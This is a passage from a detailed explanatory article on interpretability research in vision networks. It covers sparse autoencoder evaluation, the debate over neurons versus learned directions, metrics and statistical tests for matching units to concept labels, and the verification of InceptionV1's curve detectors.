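Groups of up to three latents matched the labels better than single latents for every type. On the everyday scenes, the top four images for the best single "horse" latent in a 256-latent list showed three horses and a dog, while the group's top four all showed horses. How the group is chosen also matters. For one Matryoshka autoencoder with 256 latents, greedy groups of up to ten scored 0.34 above the untrained baseline, while the ten latents that matched best individually scored 0.08 above it. When the greedy search could use up to 20 latents, half of the 312 bird attributes needed no more than five.

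All the autoencoders scored well below supervised probes trained on the same activations, so the latents only partly isolate the information about the attributes that the activations contain. If a researcher already has labels for whiskers, a probe is likely to match them better than a latent would, although it may also rely on confounds.

Autoencoders with more latents can match labels better while responding worse to edits. With CLIP and bird photographs, the label match of TopK autoencoders improved up to 2,048 latents, but their TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. On everyday scenes, label matching levelled off at about 512 to 1,024 latents. Beyond that, the TAPAScore fell for TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders, while for JumpReLU it fell only at 4,096 latents.

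Matryoshka was an exception on everyday scenes, where its TAPAScore kept rising until 2,048 latents, though it scored lower overall than the other types. With DINOv2 the declines were milder, and on birds Matryoshka did best with the longest lists.

A shortage of data may have contributed to the decline on birds, since the autoencoders were trained on only about 6,000 bird photographs. For BatchTopK and Matryoshka, reconstruction of new bird photographs got worse as the list grew, which suggests overfitting. Overfitting can't be the whole explanation, because on everyday scenes the response to edits declined even though reconstruction kept improving.

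Another possible reason is that a longer list contains more latents that match a label through a confound. In a list of 2,048 latents, the one that best matched "sports ball" had tennis scenes as its top four images, and one had no visible ball.

Autoencoders with a better label match also tended to have a better TAPAScore on birds. On everyday scenes, the correlation was close to zero for groups of latents and negative for single latents. A high match score therefore can't replace testing with edited images.

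The edits also affected latents that they should have left alone. On average, groups matched to unedited attributes switched on or off in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low, but 21% is high for a detector meant to respond to one particular attribute. Some of the switching may come from faulty edits.

### Predicting a latent's activation from captions

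Labels and edited images take a lot of work to produce, so researchers often judge autoencoders with measures that need neither. Klotz and colleagues tested one of these, the monosemanticity score, which measures the similarity of the images that activate a latent. It barely distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones or from random activations, but the TAPAScore fell to near zero for untrained autoencoders and random activations.

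Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tried a different approach that researchers had used for language models. If a short description of a latent is good, a reader should be able to use it to predict the latent's activation in new images. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Train an autoencoder on patches of images, so that each latent has an activation at each location.

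2. Divide each image into a 4-by-4 grid and have a captioning model describe every square.

3. Give a language model the captions and activations for five images that strongly activate the latent, and ask what they have in common.

4. Give a language model that description and the captions for ten other images, five that strongly activate the latent and five random ones. Ask it to predict the activation in each square.

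5. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

In one setup, shuffling the captions lowered the average score from 0.35 to −0.01, so the predictions depend on the captions' content.

They also asked 16 people to describe two latents and predict their activations. The language model, which had described these latents as "branches" and "water", scored 0.66 and 0.88, while the people averaged 0.51 and 0.63. Across 14 test images, the language model's scores correlated with the people's at 0.62, but with so few images the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. This is some evidence that people and the language model find the same images difficult, but a study of only two latents, both easy to name, can't show that the score separates good latents from bad ones.

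The captions could also cause a low score. The captioning model described textures, shapes and colours in up to 100 tokens per square, and the descriptions of latents that came from these captions were often generic. If the captions never mentioned whiskers, even a latent that detected whiskers perfectly would score badly.

Chiaburu and colleagues then compared the caption-based score with the usual measures across 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and photo collection. The score did not correlate strongly with any of them, including the monosemanticity score. Three pairs of the usual measures had correlations stronger than 0.6, although they write in their abstract that these measures don't correlate with one another.

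Two of those three correlations had the opposite sign from the one expected. For example, autoencoders with fewer active latents had more overlap between directions, whereas the theory behind autoencoders calls for both few active latents and nearly perpendicular directions. However, the overlap measure is the highest similarity between any two directions, so one duplicate pair among 12,288 latents would maximize it.

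The three types of autoencoder also differed greatly in how many latents they used at once. The table gives the average for each type over nine combinations of vision model and photo collection.

| Type | Active latents per patch | Caption-based score |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | About 6,100 | 0.26 |
| TopK | About 2,400 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | About 100 | 0.35 |

The first two types were hardly sparse, because they used at least three times as many latents for each patch as the layer had units (384 or 768). Klotz and colleagues mostly allowed 32 active latents per image. The matching pursuit autoencoder adds one latent at a time to account for what the previous ones left out. It is a fairer test of the idea, and it had the highest average score. The correlations between measures largely reflect the differences between these three designs.

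Both papers compare autoencoders mainly with one another, so neither shows whether latents make better candidates than a network's own neurons.

### The case for learned directions

Interest in autoencoders came from polysemantic neurons. Anthropic (2023) cited the cat-and-car neuron when it argued that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding. In the same year, David Klindt and colleagues searched convolutional networks for directions that would be easier to interpret than single neurons, and found some that scored higher on an automatic measure they had checked against people's judgements. They reported largely similar results for brain recordings.

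Later comparisons in vision networks also favour directions over neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) found that AlexNet's neurons gave less complete and less interpretable explanations than its principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. Of the studies here, *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to answering the question. It tested people and found that they could interpret directions from learned dictionaries more easily than neurons, especially in deeper layers.

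### The case for neurons

Cammarata thinks such results reflect flaws in older networks. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. He retrained the network with newer architectural changes meant to help deep layers learn, keeping the size and training data the same. He now describes 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer as easily interpretable.

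He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He reports that neurons in the smaller networks responded to broader concepts, not to combinations of unrelated ones, as superposition would suggest when a network has too few neurons. For example, one neuron in a smaller network might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger network has separate neurons for particular cars. If this holds up, someone searching a small network for a Siamese-cat detector might find only a general cat detector.

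Cammarata also rejects the original example of superposition. In 2019, he and Chris Olah had found a car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into several dog neurons in the next layer. They thought the network was storing "car" there for later layers to recover. He now says no later neuron reads that combination and that he never saw a second example.

This is the main evidence from vision for using neurons as candidates. It depends on his judgement of what counts as interpretable, and a neuron that is easy to describe may still respond to a confound. Results from the retrained network also can't show that the older results were wrong about the older networks. Learned directions may have been the better candidates in AlexNet, while neurons may be good enough in a network with a better design.

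According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* (2026), Cammarata revised his essay on 30 October to clarify that the cat-and-car neuron still detects cats and cars, even though he traces both responses to a V shape. The neuron might therefore satisfy a researcher looking for V-shaped outlines, but it would not satisfy one looking for cats.

Most of the other evidence for neurons comes from language models. Cammarata counts a neuron's strong positive and strong negative activations as separate "neuron poles". He estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function and about 7% have two related functions. He doesn't yet understand 2% to 4%. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable in the older GPT-2 XL. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything* (2026), points out that the 1.7%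 and 90% figures aren't directly comparable. A closer comparison is with Cammarata's new estimate for GPT-2 XL, reported by Hindustan Times, that about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons have one main meaning, although the tools had changed between the two GPT-2 XL results.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a language model's neurons are as sparse a set of features as an autoencoder's latents. Tigges and colleagues used written descriptions of neurons to predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage, with 95% accuracy. But the comparison passages were random text, which makes the task easier, just as random photographs are easy negatives for "whiskers".

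In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to a language model's output as well as what makes them fire. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron adds the name "John" both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It contributes the same name in both contexts, so its firing doesn't show whether the text is about passwords or the Bible. The result is therefore less useful for finding detectors, which requires knowing what makes a neuron fire.

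Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Klotz and colleagues found a similar gap between latents and probes in vision.

Checking the units first takes little effort because they need no extra training. If no unit matches the feature, an autoencoder offers more candidates. A researcher can also change a latent and see how the network's output changes, as one team did with a blue jay. A latent matched to a label still has to pass the same tests as a unit.

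### Concepts with several dimensions

Both sides of this debate usually look for one number per concept, but some concepts may need several. Such a concept would have a subspace, which is the set of all combinations of two or more directions, such as a plane within a layer. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, from Goodfire, where Cammarata works, argues that networks contain structures that mirror those in the world, such as the colour wheel and the months of the year. In its vision example, a rabbit's ears and face each have their own subspace.

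Suppose two units represent the ears as (r cos θ, r sin θ), where r is how clearly they are visible and θ is the angle at which they point, with 0° for upright. A latent with direction (1, 0) outputs ReLU(r cos θ). With r = 1, it gives 1 for upright ears, 0.5 for ears tilted by 60° and 0 for ears pointing sideways. It also gives 0 for hanging ears, because ReLU sets negative values to 0. This latent would look like a detector for upright ears. The length of the vector, √(a² + b²) for unit activations a and b, equals r at every angle, so it detects ears in any position, and the vector's angle gives that position.

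If a network represents ears as one two-dimensional concept, an autoencoder could cover that plane with three latents 120° apart, and an autoencoder with more latents could divide it into narrower ranges of angles. This would look like feature splitting, even though the network has only one concept. A group of latents that fires when any member fires would recover "ears" but lose the exact angle. Chiaburu and colleagues cite researchers who argue for studying such curved or many-dimensional structures instead of individual directions, and other work on concepts that need different numbers of dimensions.

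The disadvantage is that a subspace is easier to fit to labels by chance, because each added dimension gives the search more freedom. A researcher could guard against this by choosing the plane using photographs of some rabbits and testing it on photographs of others, with their ears at new angles. If the plane represents ears, turning the ears should change the angle of the activations within the plane but leave the activations' length there about the same. Hiding the ears should shrink that length towards zero.

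## How close a match counts as a detector?

Searching units, directions or latents produces a list of candidates, each with a score. Two reasonable scoring methods can give the same unit different labels. When a researcher compares thousands of units with hundreds of labels, some pairs will score well by chance.

### Precision, recall and overlap

Detector precision is the share of a unit's firings in which the concept is present. Detector recall is the share of images containing the concept that make the unit fire. IoU is the number of images where the unit fires and the concept is present, divided by the number where at least one of these is true. Network Dissection uses the same ratio but counts pixels instead of whole images.

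A hypothetical unit fires on 200 of 10,000 images. Whiskers are visible in 400 of the images, including 150 of those 200. Cats appear in 600, including 180 of the 200. Some animal appears in 3,000, including all 200.

| Label | Detector precision | Detector recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whiskers | 150/200 = 0.75 | 150/400 = 0.38 | 150/450 = 0.33 |
| Cat | 180/200 = 0.90 | 180/600 = 0.30 | 180/620 = 0.29 |
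| Animal | 200/200 = 1.00 | 200/3,000 = 0.07 | 200/3,000 = 0.07 |

"Animal" has the highest precision, followed by "cat" and then "whiskers", but "whiskers" has the highest intersection over union (IoU). A broader label covers more of the firings, so choosing a label by precision alone favors vague ones.

The best label may still be wrong. The unit misses 250 images with whiskers. If those images all show dogs and seals, "cat with visible whiskers" fits 150 images and the unit fires on every one. The IoU for that label is 150/200, or 0.75. If the missed images show cats photographed from further away, the unit may detect whiskers only in close-ups. The scores in the table are the same in both cases, so the researcher has to look at the missed images.

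Papers differ in which quantity they call precision and which they call recall, so comparing them requires checking their definitions. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) call the first quantity recall and the second precision, because they treat the label as a prediction of when the unit will fire, whereas the definitions above treat the unit as a classifier for the label. They acknowledge that the choice is arbitrary and that earlier papers conflict. In a later paper, the same three researchers swap the names.

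### Two tests that a score should pass

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary "pets" unit. Their example uses six images, of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the unit fires on the dogs and the cat.

| Label | Detector precision | Detector recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

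Precision can't separate "pet" from "animal", and recall can't separate "pet" from "dog" or "cat". IoU is perfect only for "pet".

They turned this into two tests. The Missing Labels Test removes a correct label from a random half of the images that have it, making the label too narrow. The Extra Labels Test adds the label to random images until about twice as many have it, making it too broad. A good score should fall in both tests. They required a fall of more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units. They ran the tests on real units from eight settings, covering image and language models, and on simulated units that matched their labels perfectly.

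They tested 18 metrics, and only the first five in this table passed. The figures are the shares of real units whose score fell.

| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 94% | 100% |
| F1 | 94% | 100% |
| Correlation | 99% | 100% |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% |
| Detector precision | 99% | 0% |
| Detector recall | 46% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% |
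| AUC | 95% | 59% |
| Difference in average activation | 60% | 99% |

F1 ranks labels in the same order as IoU, because it equals 2 × IoU / (IoU + 1). Correlation uses the activations themselves, so it needs no firing threshold. Cosine similarity is the same calculation without first subtracting the averages, and adding a constant to all of a unit's activations can change it a lot. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, combines precision and recall over many thresholds. AUC is the chance that an image on which the unit fires fits the label better than one on which it doesn't, counting ties as half. Two other metrics gave inconclusive results, and CLIP-Dissect uses a version of one of them.

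Most of the failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a label fits 5 of 10,000 images and a unit fires on exactly those five. Wrongly adding the label to five more images lowers accuracy only from 1 to 0.9995, because the remaining 9,990 images still count as correct. IoU excludes those 9,990 images, so it falls from 1 to 0.5.

Oikarinen and colleagues describe the tests as necessary but not sufficient, and their second experiment supports that caution. They took units with a known concept, such as the output unit for a class, and measured how consistently each metric ranked the right label above wrong ones. Correlation scored highest, at 0.88 out of 1, and IoU and F1 each scored 0.81. Detector recall scored 0.80, even though it had failed the first test badly. These results favor correlation over IoU for choosing among labels, though IoU is easier to interpret.

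### What the strongest images leave out

Researchers often check a label by showing people the images that activate a unit most strongly and asking whether the label fits. This measures only detector precision. If the top 20 images are all close-ups of cats, then "whiskers", "cat" and "animal" each fit all 20. The raters never see the photographs of horses and birds that did not activate the unit, which are the evidence against "animal". Making a label broader can't lower its precision, which is why precision scored 0% on the Extra Labels Test.

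Zhou and colleagues found a case of this in AlexNet when they compared single units with random combinations of units. The images that activated one combination most strongly seemed to show heads very consistently, but over the whole dataset that combination matched "head" less well than the best single unit did.

Mixing in some random images helps only a little. Oikarinen and colleagues tried correlation on 25 of the strongest images and 25 random ones, and the share of real units that passed the Extra Labels Test fell from nearly 100% to 60%. In the whisker example, 25 random images would contain, on average, one with whiskers and one or two with cats, so the choice between the two labels would depend on a couple of photographs. It's better to add images chosen because they have the label, regardless of how the unit responds to them.

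Testing a unit on pictures found by searching the web for a label, or generated from it, has the opposite weakness. If the pictures activate the unit, recall is high, but a label that is too narrow would also pass. For example, "Siamese cat" would pass for a unit that responds to all cats. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest combining the two checks by having people judge the images that activate the unit most strongly and using generated pictures to test recall.

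### Does AlexNet contain object detectors?

In 2015, researchers called a unit an object detector if more than 75% of the 60 images that activated it most strongly showed the same thing. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, asked whether such units should be called object detectors. They ran AlexNet on about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, and studied 5,210 units in its last three hidden layers. They compared several measures of how selective a unit is for one class.

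| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Top-60 precision | Largest share of the 60 strongest images that belong to one class | Above 0.9 for 14 units in the last hidden layer |
| CCMAS | (a − b)/(a + b), where a is the average activation for the class and b for all other images | Above 0.9 for 1,487 units in that layer |
| Recall at perfect precision | Share of the class that activates the unit more than any other image does | 0.08 at best |
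| Localist selectivity | Every image of the class activates the unit more than any other image | No units |
| Maximum informedness | Recall minus the share of other images on which the unit fires, at the best threshold | 0.91 at best |

Different measures can give very different results for the same unit. Of the 60 images that activated one unit most strongly, 59 showed Monarch butterflies, so by the 2015 standard it was a Monarch detector. But the collection had 1,241 Monarchs, so a threshold that admits only those 60 images misses 95% of them, including 72 that didn't activate the unit at all. The threshold with the highest informedness (0.82) catches far more Monarchs, but Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the images above it show something else.

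CCMAS can mislead in a different way, because a unit that responds to only one image gets a perfect score for that image's class. One real unit scored 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws.

They also showed volunteers feature visualisations of the units and asked whether these contained a familiar object, animal or place. At least 80% of the volunteers said yes for 59% of output units, but for only 4% of units in the last convolutional layer and 3% in the layer after it. Volunteers were told to answer no if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, so this result gives little information about units that detect stripes or curves.

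Newer networks gave similar results. Gale and colleagues tested 49 units that Network Dissection had labelled "bus" in three versions of GoogLeNet and VGG-16. They used 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of which showed buses. Even for the best unit, at least 40 of the 100 images that activated it most strongly did not show a bus. For the unit with the highest "bus" IoU in one of the networks, none of the top 100 images did. Gale and colleagues concluded that these networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

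### Why an imperfect unit can still be a detector

Gale and colleagues concede that how closely a unit must match a category to be called a "detector" is a matter of terminology. The strictest definition reserves the word for units with perfect precision and recall. Earlier work found such units in small recurrent networks trained to recall lists of words, including a unit for the letter "j". A looser definition would require only that, at some threshold, the unit has more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. In their view, even this definition rules out the units they studied.

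But the 99% figure depends heavily on how rare Monarchs are. A unit that fires on 90% of Monarchs and 8% of other images has an informedness of 0.82. In this collection, it would fire on about 1,100 Monarchs and 57,600 other images, so 98% of its firings would be false alarms. If half of the images were Monarchs, the same unit would have a precision of 92%. A precision or an IoU therefore means little unless the researcher also reports how common the concept was. Buses are rare too, which makes the bus units look better. On average, 100 random photographs would contain 0.3 buses, and the best unit had 58 among its top 100.

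A unit can be useful to later layers without identifying a class by itself, because the network can combine several weak signals. If three such units made their mistakes independently, all three would fire together on 73% of Monarchs and 0.05% of other images, or about 905 Monarchs and 369 false alarms. That is a precision of 71%. Real units in one layer often make the same mistakes, so the gain would usually be smaller.

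I think the more important objection is that Gale and colleagues compared units with whole object classes. A perfect whisker detector would fail as a cat detector because it would fire on dogs and miss cats seen from behind. Gale and colleagues acknowledge that the butterfly unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other classes, and the unit might detect that feature very well. Their results count against calling it a Monarch detector, but testing whether it detects, say, an orange-and-black pattern would require labels for that pattern.

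### Matches that arise by chance

Comparing 10,000 units with 300 labels requires 3 million tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, about 150,000 pairs will look significant even if no unit responds to any of the labeled concepts. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. A pair would then need a p-value below 0.05/3,000,000, or about 0.00000002.

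The unit in the first example would pass easily. Of the 200 images it fired on, 150 showed whiskers, compared with about 8 if it had fired on images at random. Chance matches are more likely in small datasets. In the earlier example with ten photographs, about ten of 10,000 random units matched the whisker label perfectly. Testing 300 labels instead of one would produce about 3,000 such matches.

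Some published methods don't correct for multiple comparisons. According to *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026), a 2023 method tests whether a unit's activations differ between images with and without a concept, but treats any p-value below 0.05 as significant no matter how many units it tests.

Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, studied TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables, on four hospital tasks such as predicting deaths. They compared its 2,304 neurons with diagnostic codes and picked the best neuron-code pair for each task, based on how high the neuron ranked among all neurons for that code and how specific it was to that code. After a Bonferroni correction, the best pair was significant for only two of the four tasks. In one of the other two, the neuron ranked first for its code,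 but the corrected p-value was 1. Some neuron always ranks first, so the ranking alone is no evidence of a detector.

The Bonferroni correction can be too strict when many units do nearly the same thing. The 2026 paper on hierarchical testing offers an alternative method, which groups a layer's units into a tree of clusters with similar activations. The method first tests whether the whole layer carries information about the target, then tests smaller clusters only within those that pass. In a layer of 500 units, the p-value threshold is 0.05 for the whole layer, 0.005 for a cluster of 50, and 0.0001 for a single unit. This keeps the chance of any false finding in the layer at 5% or less if the individual tests are valid.

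Each test checks whether a cluster carries information that the rest of the layer lacks. If ten units all respond to whiskers, any one of them could fail when tested alone because it adds almost nothing to the other nine, but the cluster of ten would pass. The method has so far been applied to a model of DNA sequences, not to images. Someone using it to look for whiskers would get a group of units and still have to work out what each one does.

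Testing on new images, as Dalal and colleagues did, is a simpler precaution. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* uses separate data for training the network, building the tree and running the tests. Oikarinen and colleagues say that a label should be tested on images that weren't used to choose it. If the search leaves 20 candidates, the correction on the new images only has to cover 20 tests, so the threshold is 0.0025 instead of 0.00000002. Photographs of the same cat have to stay in the same set, or the test will partly repeat the search. Even then, confounds can carry over to the new images.

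### Would an untrained network do as well?

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis without correction for multiple tests found brain regions that appeared to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem, and recommends repeating each analysis on networks with random weights. The p-value is then

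p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of random networks and k is how many of them score at least as well as the trained one. For whiskers, the score could be the highest IoU of any unit in the network. If 4 of 100 random networks had a unit that matched the trained network's best, p would be 5/101, or just under 0.05. Because every random network gets the same search, this also accounts for having tried many units. At least 20 random networks are needed for p to fall below 0.05 at all.

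In one of the paper's experiments, probes on every layer of the language model BERT were much better than guessing at telling whether film reviews were positive or negative, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

Song, Baek and colleagues (2020), in *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, compared responses to faces and to 15 other classes in an untrained AlexNet, and found face-selective units in its last convolutional layer. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* describes a stricter set of greyscale images with faces, scrambled faces and four kinds of object. Preferring faces among six categories is much easier than detecting them in ordinary photographs. But because this preference can appear without training, a similar preference in a trained network may not come from training.

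Comparing a trained network with a random one shows what training added, but not whether a label is right, because a random unit that responded to faces in all their forms would still be a face detector. Shuffling the labels among the images shows how good a match chance can produce. The untrained autoencoders of the previous section show how much a longer list of latents helps.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether individual units are special by replacing the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random combinations of them, a rotation that preserves all the information. The number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. With its later layers retrained, the network still reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% without the rotation. So the matches with single units in that network aren't just a result of having many labels to choose from. But about a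 fifth as many concepts still had a matching unit after the rotation, which is a reason to be careful with any label that only just passes.

### How certain is the winning label?

A probe dataset is only a sample of the images a unit could receive, so the best label in the sample may not be the best one overall. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how large the error can be. For IoU, with probability at least 1 − δ, the measured score of every label is within

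r = √( ln(2m/δ) / 2n )

of its true value, where m is the number of labels and n is the number of images in which the unit fires or the concept is present. The error shrinks as n grows, and grows slowly with the number of labels.

In the first example, n is 450 for "whiskers" and 620 for "cat". With 1,200 labels and δ = 0.05, the margins are 0.11 and 0.09. The two scores differ by 0.04, so 10,000 images aren't enough to guarantee that "whiskers" is the better label. A guarantee would take about 220,000 images, or about 90,000 if those were the only two labels considered. These are worst-case margins. The ordinary standard error of the whisker score is only about 0.02, but a gap of 0.04 is still a weak basis for choosing a label.

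Rare concepts are even harder. If a concept appears in only 10 of the 10,000 images, the margin for detector recall is 0.43 even with a single label. In simulations by Yan and colleagues, recall and AUC had much larger errors for rare concepts than precision and IoU did. Accuracy had the smallest errors, but it fails both of the earlier tests.

They also measured how stable the labels are. They drew 100 new datasets from the original one, picking images at random and allowing repeats, and relabelled every unit on each one. The table shows how often each unit's most frequent label came up, averaged over units.

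| Network | Network Dissection | CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79% | 67% |
| ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer) | 91% | 51% |
| ConvNeXt-Base (a newer convolutional network) | 28% | 54% |

For ConvNeXt, it took an average of seven Network Dissection labels to cover 90% of the runs. Reporting such a set is more honest than reporting only the top label, and it takes little extra computing time. For CLIP-Dissect, 100 repetitions added about 30% to the running time, because the activations are computed only once.

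Yan and colleagues give a formula for the probability that the set contains the right label. It assumes that the right label is on the original list and beats the others by a clear margin. It also treats the 100 datasets as independent, although they all come from the same photographs. In addition, the formula in the theorem differs from the one in its proof. The repetitions are therefore more useful for spotting weakly supported labels, which change from run to run, than for confirming stable ones, which may still be wrong. For example, a whisker unit could be labelled "cat" in every run if "whiskers" is missing from the list.

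## How was the curve detector confirmed?

In 2020 and 2021, OpenAI researchers including Cammarata and Olah tested their claim that ten units in mixed3b, the fifth layer of InceptionV1, detect curves. They tested it far more thoroughly than researchers test most units' labels, and the work took months instead of the week they had expected.

The ten units respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. Nearly everyone accepted that early layers have edge detectors, but many researchers doubted reports of units for ears or faces. Olah and colleagues saw curves as a useful test case because curves fall between the two. A short program can also draw curves at any size and angle, and mixed3b is close enough to the pixels that the group could trace the computation back through every earlier layer. Even so, curves are hard for conventional software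 to find reliably in ordinary photographs.

### Four claims in one label

People who argue about whether a unit "detects curves" may mean different things by the phrase. The group separated four claims, and the table also applies them to whiskers.

| Claim | For the curve units | For a whisker unit |
|---|---|---|
| Causality | Curves raise the activation, not something that accompanies curves | Whiskers raise it, not the muzzle behind them |
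| Generality | Curves of many sizes, colours and textures do so | So do dark and pale whiskers, on cats, dogs and seals |
| Purity | The unit has no meaningful second function | Grass and wires leave it silent |
| Family | Together, the units cover every orientation | Other units respond to whiskers pointing other ways |

A unit can satisfy one claim without satisfying the others. For example, a unit that fired for curves of every size and colour but also for patches of blue sky would have generality without purity. None of the four claims is about whether the network uses the unit.

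### One unit across its whole range

Most of the detailed tests used a unit called 3b:379. Feature visualisation produced curves every time, even when the researchers rewarded the optimisation for producing varied images. This is evidence that curves cause the unit to fire and that nothing else triggers it about as strongly. It doesn't rule out weaker triggers, and feature visualisation can fail in other ways.

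The group then looked at natural images from the whole range of activations, including values before ReLU. These pre-ReLU values average about −200 for this unit and are above zero in about 11% of cases. The highest values came from clear curves like those in the feature visualisation. Weakly positive values came from flawed curves, such as those that were too flat or slightly rotated. Images with values near zero mostly showed straight lines or no arc, and the lowest values came from curves more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation.

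Many of the images that activated the unit most strongly showed clocks, so the researchers checked which part of each image was responsible. They used attribution, which multiplies each earlier unit's activation by its weight. For example, if a unit that responds to small curves has an activation of 20 at the clock's rim and a weight of 3, it contributes 60. The researchers turned these contributions into pictures, which showed that the images activated the unit because of their curves.

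Cammarata also labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing their activations. He sampled the same number from each activation range and sorted them into four groups: curves near the preferred orientation, imperfect curves, curves more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation, and unrelated images. The groups separated cleanly by activation, but he had noticed no curve in many of the images that activated the unit. Attribution revealed subtle curves in many of these. After looking at hundreds of curves, he began to see afterimages, which made faint curves hard to judge. The researchers suggest that the unit may detect faint curves better than a person can.

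That conclusion overstates the evidence for the unit, because the attribution pictures show what earlier units contributed, and many of those units are themselves simpler curve detectors. If one of them mistakenly fired on a tuft of fur, the picture would show a curve there too.

Sampling equally from every activation range also makes strong activations look common, though they are very rare. When the group weighted the labels by how often each activation level occurs, most of the images labelled as curves activated the unit weakly or not at all. This could mean that the unit misses most curves, but a small rate of labelling errors could produce the same result. Suppose 50 of 10,000 images contain a curve and the unit fires on all 50. If the labeller mistakes 1% of the other images for curves, about 100 more images are labelled as curves, and measured recall falls from 100% to 33%. Partly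 for this reason, the group did not report precision and recall.

The researchers calculated how much each kind of image contributes to the unit's average activation, so that strong firings count for more. Suppose 100 images without curves each activate a unit at 10, and 10 images with curves each activate it at 150. Curves cause only 9% of the firings, but they contribute 1,500 of the total activation of 2,500, or 60%. For unit 3b:379, curves and imperfect curves together contributed 55%. The researchers attribute the other 45% to labelling errors and noisy images. But a unit that also responded weakly to something else could produce the same figure, so other tests are needed to show that the unit detects only curves.

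### Drawn curves, corners and rotated photographs

Clear curves are rare in photographs, and nobody has measured their radius or orientation, so the group drew curves and varied both properties, a method borrowed from research on biological vision. The best drawings raised the activation of 3b:379 to 24 standard deviations above its average on natural images. The unit responded to a wide range of radii, and changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. Because the drawings leave out the objects that curves belong to in photographs, such as clock faces, they are better evidence than photographs that the curve itself activates the unit and that the unit responds to curves in general.

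Straight edges in the right orientation also activated the unit somewhat, so it might have been responding to any shape running in roughly the right direction. To test this, the researchers drew corners from two straight lines. A corner activated the unit when either line matched the direction of the preferred curve, and most strongly when both lines matched the curve as closely as possible. The researchers then rounded the corner in steps, and the highest activation rose with each step. The response to corners therefore looks like a partial match to a curve rather than a separate function.

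The drawings also showed a weakness in the detector, since barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could change its activation by several standard deviations. The researchers suspect that less restricted changes to an image could have an even larger effect. Short lines perpendicular to the curve also raise the activation, and the researchers don't know why. They suggest that the lines may match wheel spokes and the marks on clocks, that responding to them may help the network detect fur, or that the response may be a side effect of how the network computes curves. If the network uses these units to detect fur, the purity claim would need qualifying.

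To test the family claim, the group took photographs that activated one curve unit, rotated them and recorded all ten units. Each unit's activation rose and fell around its preferred orientation, and as one unit stopped firing, another started. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, write this property as

f(g · x) = g · f(x)

where x is the image, g a rotation and f(x) the list of ten activations. On the left, g rotates the image. On the right, it moves the activations along the list. With ten evenly spaced units, rotating the image by 36 degrees would move each activation one place.

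The equation holds only approximately because the real units are not evenly spaced in orientation. They leave two large gaps and some smaller ones where none of the ten responds strongly. Other units, called double curve detectors, respond to curves at two very different orientations and partly fill these gaps.

### Reading the weights

The weights show how the network computes the curve detector's response. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, the first units respond to short stripes and edges, and later units combine these into lines and small curves, which mixed3b combines into full curves.

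In the last step, Olah and colleagues examined the 5-by-5 grid of weights that connects a small-curve unit to a full-curve unit. If both units prefer the same orientation, the positive weights form an arc, so a small curve at any point along the arc adds to the full-curve unit's input. If they prefer opposite orientations, the weights along the arc are negative.

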